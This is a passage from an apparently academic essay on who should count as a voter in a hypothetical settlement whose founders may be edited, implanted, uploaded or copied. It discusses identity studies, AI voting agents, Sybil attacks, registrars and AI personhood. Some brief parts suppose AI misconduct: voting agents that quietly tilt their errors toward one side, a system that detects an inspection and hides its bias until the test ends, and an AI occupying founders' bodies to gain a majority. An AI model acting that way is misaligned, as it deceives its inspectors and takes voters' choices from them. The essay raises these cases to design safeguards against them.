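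### Whether people think a changed character is the same person

A promise of equality protects David's vote only if he is still David. On the biological view he is, because the same organism has lived throughout. Psychological theories also allow him to remain David through great change if it is gradual, but a sudden edit to his motives would weaken the psychological connection to his earlier self.

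Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who will inherit vast estates and signs a document that gives the land to the peasants. Only his wife can revoke it. He asks her to refuse if he ever changes his mind, and to regard the man who asks as a corrupted later self, not as her husband. A founder could leave a similar instruction with the registrar to remove them from the register if they ever give up the charter's ideals.

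Experiments suggest that people's judgments about whether someone is still the same person after a change depend on whether they approve of the change. Tobia (2015), in *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, asked 140 people about a railway worker who survives an iron spike through the head. Half read that a kind man became cruel, and half that a cruel man became kind. They then rated whether he was still the same person, on a scale from 1 (strongly agree that he was) to 7 (strongly agree that the original man no longer existed). The average was 3.26 when he became cruel and 2.61 when he became kind.

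In a second experiment, another 140 people read either Parfit's story or a reversed version, in which the young man wants to keep the land and later wants to give it away. This time, calling him the "same person" also meant that he could release his wife from her promise. The averages were 3.63 for the man who lost his socialist ideals and 2.85 for the man who gained them. The effect was modest in both experiments, and all four averages were below the midpoint of 4, which means that participants on the whole saw even a kind man who had turned cruel as the same person.

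Participants apparently thought that giving land to peasants was an improvement, but an assembly of landowners might have thought it a change for the worse. An official who asks whether David is "still himself" may therefore be judging David's politics. In *Flowers for Algernon*, a novel that Tobia discusses, surgery temporarily makes a man with a mental disability brilliant. Readers tend to see the brilliant man as the original Charlie but his later decline as a kind of death, although it returns him to roughly the abilities he started with. If David gave up his treatments, his neighbours might feel that they had lost him just as he became most like the man who signed. In *Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics*, Tobia urges caution about this effect because so many medical decisions involve enhancement or decline.

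The tendency to see moral improvement as reflecting a person's true self seems robust. In a large replication, *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* (2025), about 800 participants rated how much different changes reflected a person's true self. Morally good changes averaged 6.81, neutral ones 5.74 and bad ones 5.23.

People tend to think a person's identity has changed more when he becomes worse than when he becomes better, but his consent can remove that difference. *Addiction, Identity, Morality* (Earp et al., 2019) varied whether a man named Jim became a better or a worse person and whether he endorsed the change. When he endorsed it, people thought his identity had changed almost equally in both cases, with average scores of 76.0 for the good change and 75.5 for the bad one. When he did not, they thought it had changed much more if he became worse. This is encouraging for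 a roster of founders, because officials can investigate whether a founder agreed to a treatment without judging the result. An endorsement would mean little, however, if the treatment itself had produced it.

These studies may also confuse being the same person with being similar, a criticism that Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu (2020) discuss in *The moral self and moral duties*. Someone who calls a friend "a different person" since his divorce means that he has changed, not that he is literally someone else. Everett and colleagues therefore asked participants about moral duties to the changed person as well as about identity. The founders could learn more by asking one another directly whether a changed founder should keep the vote.

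### From implant to joint mind

Carla's values may never change suddenly, but an increasing share of her thinking happens outside her brain. Alma's surgeons gradually replaced her neurons with devices that each did only what the old neuron had done, whereas Carla's system also brings in information and judgements that were never hers.

Her first implant has real counterparts. Blodgett-Ford describes an experiment in which the engineer Kevin Warwick felt a pulse in his own nervous system whenever a volunteer closed a hand, and a 2020 demonstration in which the company Neuralink showed a pig's brain activity live. Neuralink put its first implant in a person in January 2024 and two years later reported 21 trial participants. People with paralysis use such devices to move a cursor by intending to move. In another trial, published in 2024, researchers turned a man's attempts to speak into text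 with about 97% accuracy. These implants mainly read signals from the brain and do not store memories or form opinions for their users.

If Carla uses an implant like these to mark her ballot, the vote is hers, as it would be if she used a pen. However, speech implants use a language model to choose the most likely words when the signal is unclear. This helps in conversation, but when Carla votes, the device should ask her to confirm her choice.

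Blodgett-Ford notes that the US Voting Rights Act lets voters who need help because of blindness or another disability choose anyone to give it except their employer, their union, or an agent of either. The law thus excludes helpers who have power over the voter. A company that can alter Carla's memory aid or switch it off has more power over her than most employers have over their workers, so a similar rule might bar it from helping her vote.

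Next, the system drafts Carla's opinions and she approves them. This has also begun in a small way. In 2025 a Neuralink user who cannot speak was choosing his replies in conversation from a chatbot's suggestions. The vote is still Carla's if she reads the drafts and rejects some, but it is less clear what her approval adds if she has approved the last thousand without a change. However, plenty of people vote for whatever their party recommends, and their votes are still considered their own.

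Later Carla stops reading the drafts and lets the system vote. In *One Person, One Bot*, Lavi (2025) proposes this arrangement for a whole society. Each citizen would have an AI agent that reflects their political views, ethical intuitions and spending priorities. The agents would read and vote on every bill, so that large societies could return to direct democracy. Citizens would decide how much freedom to give their agents and could step in on any question. Lavi compares the agent to a lawyer the citizen employs rather than to a political clone.

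On that comparison, the vote is Carla's as long as she can instruct, overrule and dismiss the agent. Blodgett-Ford's discussion of children in court suggests that the agent must also vote as Carla wants. Some courts appoint a guardian to argue for a child's best interests, while others appoint a lawyer to argue for what the child wants. An agent that votes for what it calculates to be good for Carla is acting as her guardian, and she has in effect lost her vote. The agent's authority to vote must also end if she dies or falls into a permanent coma, because otherwise an AI would take her place on the roster.

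Finally, Carla and the system think as one. They no longer exchange drafts, and neither could reconstruct the other's part in a decision. Under the biology rule, this joint mind still has a vote because Carla's body is alive, even though the founders adopted the rule to keep AI out. Under the roster rule, it has a vote if it is continuous enough with Carla. Blodgett-Ford imagines an AI that occupies a human body through neural implants, and perhaps several bodies at once. An AI that occupied 501 founders would control every ordinary motion under the biology rule. Unlike a fusion of founders, this would leave the number of bodies at the polls unchanged. Blodgett-Ford suggests that if a single mind totally controlled a group of duplicates, the group should count as one voter, and the settlement could treat the occupied founders the same way. That would end the AI's majority, but it would also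 take 500 votes from people who may have been its victims.

A supplier could gain influence long before that. Suppose 300 founders use agents from one company, and the agents misread their owners 5% of the time. Mistakes that fall evenly on both sides roughly cancel out, but if the company tilts them all one way, 15 votes change sides, and a motion that would have failed by 486 to 514 passes by 501 to 499. No single founder would notice, since every agent is still right 95% of the time. Lavi worries that somebody could manipulate the agents through the digital media they learn from, and calls power "the most pressing worry", because building the system takes a central organiser who must then give up control. Counting the agents offers no protection if they are not really separate. In *AI and Democracy* (2024), Schwitzgebel asks how to count AI entities that share some of their thinking on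 one central server. He also raises the case of people with AI wired into their bodies, but does not settle it.

### A cap on artificial parts

The settlement could limit how much of a voter may be artificial. This limit would be even harder to apply to Carla than to someone with replaced neurons, because her brain is intact and the AI is an addition, so officials would have to compare a brain with a computer. They could compare processing, stored memories or the share of decisions each makes, and might get a different answer each time.

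A cap would also miss much of the influence it is meant to limit. A founder who always votes the way an AI on her phone tells her to has no artificial parts, while a founder with an artificial heart and two hearing implants has several that don't affect her opinions. Suppliers could avoid the cap by keeping the AI outside the skull. The cap might also exclude people who depend on implants to communicate. Blodgett-Ford asks whether Stephen Hawking would have lost his vote if he could have communicated only through neural implants.

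### A test of independence

Officials could instead test whether Carla's choices are her own. They might disconnect the system for a week and ask her to vote again on twenty recent motions. If she gave the same answer on nineteen, the system would seem to have had little effect on her choices. If she matched only eleven, about as many as expected by chance, the choices may have come from the system. But they may also have been hers, because she cannot recall the arguments without the memories stored in it, much as another founder might struggle without his notes and reading glasses.

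A fairer version of the test would leave Carla connected but replace her system with a rival company's. If her votes on taxes changed with the supplier, the supplier was probably shaping them. Yet someone who always follows a newspaper's advice might also vote differently after changing newspapers. A test that only merged founders had to take would hold them to a standard that many ordinary voters fail. Blodgett-Ford doubts that officials would apply any test of mental capacity fairly, given the history of literacy tests.

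Testing the suppliers would be better. Inspectors could give a company's system the profiles of 1,000 invented founders with known views and check whether its mistakes favour one side. Fifty mistakes in the same direction would be very unlikely to happen by chance. A system might detect the test and hide its bias until the test ended, so the settlement should also limit how many founders one company may serve. With a limit of 100, the same 5% tilt would move five votes instead of fifteen. This protection is modest, but it does not require anyone to judge how much of the original founder remains.

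### Approval by earlier selves

Bostrom and Shulman suggest a safeguard for digital minds that change themselves, in which an earlier saved state of the mind observes the effects of a change and then approves or vetoes it. Suppose Alma's upload wants to remove its fear of conflict. Technicians save a version, make the edit and let the edited Alma live for six months. They then start the saved version, show it what the edited Alma has done and ask for its verdict. The saved version does not have the new motives, so they cannot lead it to approve the edit.

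The charter would have to say what happens after a veto. Restoring the old version would destroy six months of the edited Alma's life, possibly against her will. Suspending her vote until she reversed the change would be milder, but it would still pressure her heavily to reverse it. The saved version is itself a running copy, so the charter would also need a rule denying it a separate ballot. If the edit had made Alma far more intelligent, she might convince her earlier self of almost anything, so the saved version should also see records of her conduct and hear from her critics.

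Choosing which version to consult is difficult too. If each edit needs approval only from the version just before it, small changes add up. Suppose every edit preserves 95% of what Alma cared about before it, and each saved version accepts that much change. After twenty edits, about 36% would remain. Requiring approval from the version saved on the day of the signing would stop the drift, but a mind that had learned nothing since the founding would then control her for centuries. Consulting a version saved ten years earlier might be a reasonable compromise, although it would only slow the drift.

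David and Carla could not use this safeguard, because nobody can save and restart a biological brain. They could name trusted friends to judge a change, as Parfit's Russian relied on his wife, but friends can die, quarrel or change their own minds.

Requiring a founder's earlier self to approve her edits protects her against changes she would have rejected. It gives the other founders much less protection, because the earlier self may want something they would never have accepted. For example, if Alma knowingly sold her loyalty to a faction, the version she saved that morning would approve the sale.

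## Proving who is a founder and settling disputes

Alma's saved version can veto an edit only if officials are sure that the mind they have started is that version. Every rule for uploads and copies also requires someone to know how many copies of a founder exist and where each came from. If only originals may vote, for example, officials must know which of two identical minds came first.

### Fingerprints, keys and memories

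Fingerprints and iris scans work fairly well for founders who still have their bodies. Ford (2020), in *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy*, puts the error rates of good systems at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. That is good enough to unlock a phone, but to find duplicates officials must compare every founder with every other. A roll of 1,000 contains 499,500 pairs, so taking one fingerprint from each founder would produce about 5 to 50 false matches. India's Aadhaar system reduces the problem by recording ten fingerprints and two irises from each person. These methods don't work for Alma's upload, because it has no fingers or irises to scan, and every copy of it could produce the same stored image of Alma's prints.

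Computers usually prove their identity with a secret key. The registrar sends a fresh random message, the founder signs it with the key, and anyone can check the signature against a public key on file. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) applies this test to AI agents, where a valid signature proves that the agent possesses the key. If Boris's upload carries the key in its memory, copying the mind also copies the key, and all ten Borises can sign. Keeping the key in a tamper-resistant chip avoids this, but then whoever holds the chip has the vote. Ford doubts that any single device could withstand a determined attacker who physically controls it.

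The registrar could instead change the secret each time a founder uses it. Suppose a thief copies Boris's upload on Monday and both minds log in on Friday. The first to log in receives a new secret, and the second fails because its secret is out of date. The registrar then knows that two minds have held Boris's secret, but not which is the copy. If the thief's copy logged in first, the genuine Boris is locked out.

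Memory tests can accept the wrong claimant and reject the right one. Every copy of Boris knows who sat beside him at the founding meeting, while a 90-year-old biological founder may have forgotten. A program trained on Boris's diary might also pass. Questions about more recent events can tell East from West, since only East read the draft budget that evening, but they can't settle the dispute over which of them is Boris.

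Officials could also look for founders who behave suspiciously alike. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends statistical checks like this for AI agents, similar to those online marketplaces use to find fake reviews. These checks would catch careless copies, but they might also flag separate people who behave alike, such as long-married couples.

### Gatherings and credentials

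Ford's own proposal does not require people to identify themselves, and they may even wear masks. At a "pseudonym party", people gather in an enclosed space before a deadline, when the organisers shut the doors. Everyone then leaves through a supervised exit and registers one anonymous digital token, which is valid for voting until the next party. Bystanders can film the exit and compare the number of people with the published list of tokens. Towns holding parties at the same time share a deadline, so nobody can attend two, and secretly chosen visitors from other towns check that the organisers have not invented attendees. The method relies on each person having one body, which can be in only one place at a time.

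Ford wants every human being to be able to take part, so Boris's daughter would get a token too. To keep her out, the settlement would have to check names at the door, which brings back the documents and fingerprints that Ford set out to avoid. With that check, the party would work well for the biology rule, but not for uploads. Ford says only that people have one body each "at present". Ten copies of Boris could arrive in ten robots and collect ten tokens, and a single mind might operate several robots by remote control.

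Uploading would also defeat Ford's protection against vote-buying. Each attendee enters a private booth and prints one real token and several fake ones. Only the attendee knows which is real, so a buyer can never be sure he is getting the real one. But a buyer who obtained a copy of an uploaded founder made after the booth visit could question the copy in private, for as long as he liked, about which token is real.

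Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, propose a digital credential that lets people prove to a website that they are human without revealing who they are. An issuer gives each person at most one, and holders must renew it or prove themselves again from time to time, which limits theft and resale. The scheme relies on AI being unable to pass as a person offline or break the best cryptography, and either could change. Adler and colleagues use "person" to mean a human being, so an issuer would turn Alma's upload away. They also want several competing issuers, each with its own limit of one per person, so a settlement that accepted credentials from five issuers could receive five ballots from one founder.

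With a single issuer, though, a credential would limit a founder's copies to one vote between them, because its holder appears to each website under a fixed pseudonym. If Boris obtained a credential before he uploaded and all ten copies inherited it, they would appear at the online polling station as one voter. The first copy to vote would use the only ballot, leaving the other nine without a say.

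AI developers have a similar problem with software agents. According to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), tests that prove a human is unique do not work for agents that can be copied for almost nothing, and no current standard guarantees that AI voters can be counted as distinct. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests giving each human one root credential and tying every agent to its human, so that others can see when several agents belong to the same person. The settlement could do the same with copies. Boris would receive his root credential while he still had a body, and each copy would carry a certificate naming him.

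In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) distinguish "thin" identity, which ties an AI's actions to a human, from "thick" identity, which sorts AIs into separate, lasting agents with goals of their own. They consider thick identity far harder to establish. A rule that makes copies share a vote needs only thin identity, but one that gives copies their own votes once they have diverged needs both.

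### Why somebody has to keep the register

In a Sybil attack, one participant poses as many to gain influence in a system. John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) showed that without a trusted authority to certify identities, computers that know each other only through messages can prevent this only under conditions that no large network could meet.

Suppose the settlement has no registrar and tests claimants by making each solve a computing puzzle within a minute. A founder with fifty times the minimum hardware can solve fifty puzzles in that time and pass as fifty people. The limit of fifty holds only if everyone takes the test at once. Otherwise, the founder can keep retaking it on the same machine under new names.

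Requiring ten accepted members to vouch for a newcomer is no better, because ten conspirators can vouch for as many invented members as they like. Even a lone cheat with an ordinary computer can succeed if the honest members do their checks at different times, by presenting a different false identity to each group of ten. With 999 honest founders, that makes 99 false identities.

Copies create a further difficulty that Douceur does not discuss. Douceur's attacker is one computer pretending to be many, but ten Borises really are ten minds, so even a perfect test of whether claimants are distinct would pass them all. Deciding who is a founder requires knowing where each mind came from, which no puzzle can establish. Somebody has to have recorded it at the time, so the case for a registrar is even stronger here than for computer networks.

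A registrar can still make mistakes. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur gives no method for ensuring that each participant gets only one certificate. In practice, officials have to check in person, and they must also find and cancel stolen certificates. Checking in person is expensive for a network of millions, but a settlement with a closed franchise could enrol its 1,000 founders in a day, while all of them were still biological, and never have to enrol anyone again.

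The registrar would then be the most powerful official in the settlement. *Toward Web 4.0* treats reliance on a single registrar as something a good design should avoid. The founders could instead have rival factions choose three registrars and require two of them to sign every entry.

### Copies that nobody recorded

The register would have to list every scan, copy, merger and deletion, with its time and the mind it came from. Honest uploads would probably welcome this, since Hanson expects ems to want reliable records of their copy history. The registrar could also compare files. Two uploads from one scan would share countless details of wiring that unrelated brains would not, so a comparison could reveal their common origin, much as a DNA test does. This could expose a copy of Boris posing as Carla, but the registrar still couldn't tell which of two identical files was older, and a copy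 might alter itself enough to hide the match.

No register can prove that unrecorded copies do not exist, because that requires inspecting the computers. Bostrom and Shulman hold that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware capable of housing digital minds, including by monitoring privately owned machines. Their main concern is abuse rather than elections. Someone could create, imprison or torture a mind inside a computer without anyone noticing, so they think digital minds may need something like child protection services.

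The search would have to be very wide, because a slow or stored copy needs little hardware. Hanson thinks regulating copying would take strong global coordination and strong surveillance, which would be hard to achieve. The settlement's inspectors could not enter a data centre abroad.

Bostrom and Shulman's digital inspector would protect privacy by forgetting everything except whether it found a crime. They add that its code could be public, so everybody could check how it works. But forgetting also destroys the evidence. If the inspector reports an illegal copy on Boris's server, Boris cannot challenge its reasons, because nobody has them any more. The settlement could freeze the machine after such a report and send in a second inspector from a different maker. Bostrom and Shulman also concede that encryption may make some things easier to hide. Inspection would also be more intrusive for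 uploads, because inspectors who search the computer that Alma's upload runs on can see her thoughts, whereas on a biological founder's computer they see his files.

Voting rules can reduce how much inspection the settlement needs. If each entry on the roster has exactly one ballot, a hidden copy adds no votes unless it can impersonate another founder or replace the registered mind. Officials might then inspect only the machines that registered voters run on. Searches of any other hardware would have to be justified by the welfare of the minds running on it. A limit on how often founders may copy themselves, however, could not be enforced without those wider searches.

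### Stolen copies

Hanson expects most ems to fear the theft of their minds, because it could lead to torture, slavery, exposed secrets and lost investments. Founders could also lose their votes. Suppose the charter divides Alma's vote equally among all her copies, and a thief makes nine copies of her upload. She now has a tenth of her vote. The stolen copies share her opinions, so at first they would vote as she does, but the thief could edit them or lock them up on polling day, leaving nine-tenths of her vote unused. A joint vote, decided by a majority of the copies, is more vulnerable because two edited copies can outvote Alma and control her entire vote. By doing this to 301 uploaded opponents, the faction of 200 would control 501 votes with 602 stolen copies.

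The charter can protect a founder who is copied without her consent by counting only the copies she authorised in advance. Alma then keeps her whole vote however many copies a thief runs. It is harder to decide how to treat the stolen copy, which remembers signing the charter and has done nothing wrong. Bostrom and Shulman write that pirating a digital mind can be tantamount to kidnapping and human trafficking, which makes the copy a victim of the crime. Deleting it would kill the victim, and permanently denying it a vote would penalise it for how it came to exist.

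But giving every stolen copy a vote would encourage founders to stage thefts. Boris, for example, could leave a scan of himself unlocked so that a friend could take and run it. Boris and the copy would then each have a vote.

One solution is to give the stolen copy the thief's vote, which keeps the total at 1,000 votes. A faction that steals from its own members then gains nothing, and one that steals from an opponent gives that opponent's side an extra vote. But a thief from outside the settlement has no vote to lose, and a thief who makes fifty copies has only one vote to give them. The rule also gives founders a reason to stage a theft and frame a rival, so a court would need strong proof. When no vote can be transferred, the copy could receive a home, legal protection and the thief's money instead. This would still be an injustice to the copy, but probably a smaller one than adopting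 a rule that encourages people to make more copies like it.

Courts would also struggle to punish the right mind when a founder's copies break the rules. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna always gets blamed for what either does wrong. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter her. If both are content as long as either one succeeds, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crimes so that Betty can carry on. The law has to treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second. A similar problem arose in Brazil, where a court ordered two identical twins to both pay child support because a DNA test could not tell which was the father and neither would admit it.

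Newly made copies with shared aims resemble the second pair. Suspending Boris's whole line would deter them, but it would also punish a copy that separated years before the offence and knew nothing about it. A fairer rule would hold a copy responsible for what its predecessor did before they split, since it made those choices and remembers them, but not for what its siblings did afterwards. A court would then use the date of each split in the register to decide who was guilty. Hanson suggests that archived copies could help establish what somebody knew and intended, so a court might start a version of Boris saved the night before the crime and question it.

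### Who decides

If the founders rule on disputed claims themselves, each would be judging claims that affect the value of their own vote. Suppose the assembly divides 501 to 499 on most questions, and 249 of the minority have uploaded. If the majority finds that none of the 249 is "the same person" as the founder on the roster, the split becomes 501 to 250, which gives the majority two-thirds of the vote, enough to amend the charter.

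Barring founders from voting on their own cases makes matters worse. In an assembly divided 500 to 500, whichever side brings the first challenge wins it by 500 to 499. A minority can win too if it may challenge many opponents in one motion and none of them may vote on it. The faction of 200 would have to challenge 601 opponents at once, the same as the number of copies it would otherwise need. Even honest founders would be biased, since the experiments on moral change suggest that people are more likely to see someone as a different person when they dislike what he has become.

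Legislatures have faced this problem before. Until 1770 the British House of Commons settled disputed elections by a vote of the whole House, and members largely voted for their own party's candidate. Parliament then gave the cases to committees chosen partly by lot, and in 1868 to judges.

The settlement could also require a unanimous jury of twelve founders, chosen by lottery, to remove somebody. If the assembly were evenly divided, the jury would come entirely from the accuser's side less than once in 4,000 draws. A faction with 90% of the founders would get such a jury 28% of the time, so the protection is weakest for the smallest minorities. Permanent judges would be more consistent, but if the assembly appoints them, a lasting majority can choose judges who share its views about uploads. If outsiders appoint them, founders' votes depend on judges chosen by people who have no vote themselves.

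A fixed formula would remove the judges' discretion in the cases it covers, but it would give power to the people who draft it and those who supply the facts it depends on. The charter might provide that after a founder's death the vote passes to whichever authorised upload started first. A technician could then choose the voter by starting one upload a second before another. Judges would still have to interpret the formula in cases its drafters did not foresee, such as a merger of two half-edited copies.

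An AI registrar could apply the rules without belonging to a faction. Bostrom and Shulman discuss "treaty bots", AI systems that enforce an agreement or a constitution, and how parties who distrust each other might come to trust one. They could build it together, but a cleverer party might hide a flaw in it. It is safer for the less capable party to design the system and the more capable one to inspect it. In the settlement, the ordinary founders would build the registrar and David would check it. This fails if they cannot build a good enough one. Whoever maintains the registrar would also always have a chance to change its decisions, and Bostrom and Shulman warn that humans would find it hard to verify even a trustworthy AI. The founders could let the registrar propose decisions and keep a jury for appeals, though the jurors would need to understand its evidence.

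### Asking a founder from the archive

Much of the difficulty comes from not knowing what the founders meant by "founder". Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman consider a way to find out in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), which argues that advanced AI could make institutions stable for millions of years or longer. Error-correcting digital storage can preserve information almost indefinitely, including a far more detailed account of people's values than a written constitution. If brain emulation works, it could also preserve whole minds, so an institution could consult emulations of the people who wrote its rules when a new case arises.

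Suppose the woman who drafted the settlement's voting clause has died, and technicians start an emulation of her made on the day of the signing. They ask whether she meant the roster to include copies. She may remember exactly what she meant, which would be better evidence than any minutes. But if she had never thought about copies, her answer would be a new decision. She would also be only one of a thousand founders who agreed to the words, and some of the others may have understood them differently.

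The people who run the emulation can strongly influence its answer. They choose the question and the background material, and if they dislike the reply, they can restart the emulation from the same file and try different wording. Wording can change the answer a great deal, as it did in De Freitas and Rips's experiments. The charter should therefore allow only one consultation for each dispute, with both sides present and a public record.

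Under the biology rule, the emulation is not itself a founder, although officials could still use its testimony, as a court might read a dead drafter's letters. Under the roster rule, its claim is about as strong as that of any upload restored from a backup, since it remembers signing, its original is dead, and no one else is using her line. If officials treat its word as authoritative because it is the drafter, they can hardly then deny it a ballot on the grounds that it is someone else. But if they accept it as a founder, whoever controls the archive can restore dead founders as voters. The emulation would also have an interest in the case, since a ruling that the roster includes emulations would give it a vote.

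The founders could separate the roles of voter and interpreter by agreeing in advance that anyone who leaves an emulation to interpret the settlement gives up the emulation's claim to vote. The emulation would remember consenting to this. It could not vote, but if its interpretations were final, it would have more power over the franchise than any voter. The founders could reduce that power by treating its testimony as evidence that a jury may reject. They would still have to decide what they owe a conscious mind that is switched on for an afternoon of questioning and then switched off.

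### Whether anything replicable should have a vote

These procedures would be unnecessary if uploads could not be legal persons. In her May 2026 blog post *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy*, Joanna Bryson argues that nobody can build an artefact that is a human's peer, so granting one legal personhood would break both justice and democracy. If given responsibility, she writes, anything that people can manufacture and quickly replicate would become "just a vector of power for capital". Whoever could pay for the most copies would have the most legal persons on their side.

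This is a good argument against giving every copy a vote, but it is weaker against vote-sharing rules, under which extra copies bring no extra votes. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) offers a more general reply. It treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can assign separately, which allows for "sanctionability without suffrage". For example, when a ship causes harm and its owner is out of reach, a maritime court can arrest the ship and sell it to pay for the harm, without this implying that ships should vote. A copy could likewise own property and answer for its crimes without adding a vote.

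Bryson's premise about artefacts also fits Alma's upload badly, because engineers built the computer but did not design the mind, which grew up in a human body and has decades of human relationships. Bryson adds that acknowledging too little power in humans also breaks justice and democracy. If the upload is still Alma, excluding it would mean acknowledging too little power in a human.

Owners of capital could still influence elections even if each founder has only one vote. The owner of Alma's server could threaten to switch her off, or edit her opinions before an election. No landlord has that much power over a biological founder. The settlement could require uploaded voters to run on hardware that they or the public own, with inspectors to check for tampering.

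Leibo and colleagues' approach also has a drawback for Alma. If society can separate the vote from the rest of personhood, it can take away her vote while leaving her property and legal protection intact. Leibo and colleagues hold that personhood is always a collective decision, with no deeper fact that determines it. In the settlement, the assembly would make that decision unless the founders had already given it to someone else.
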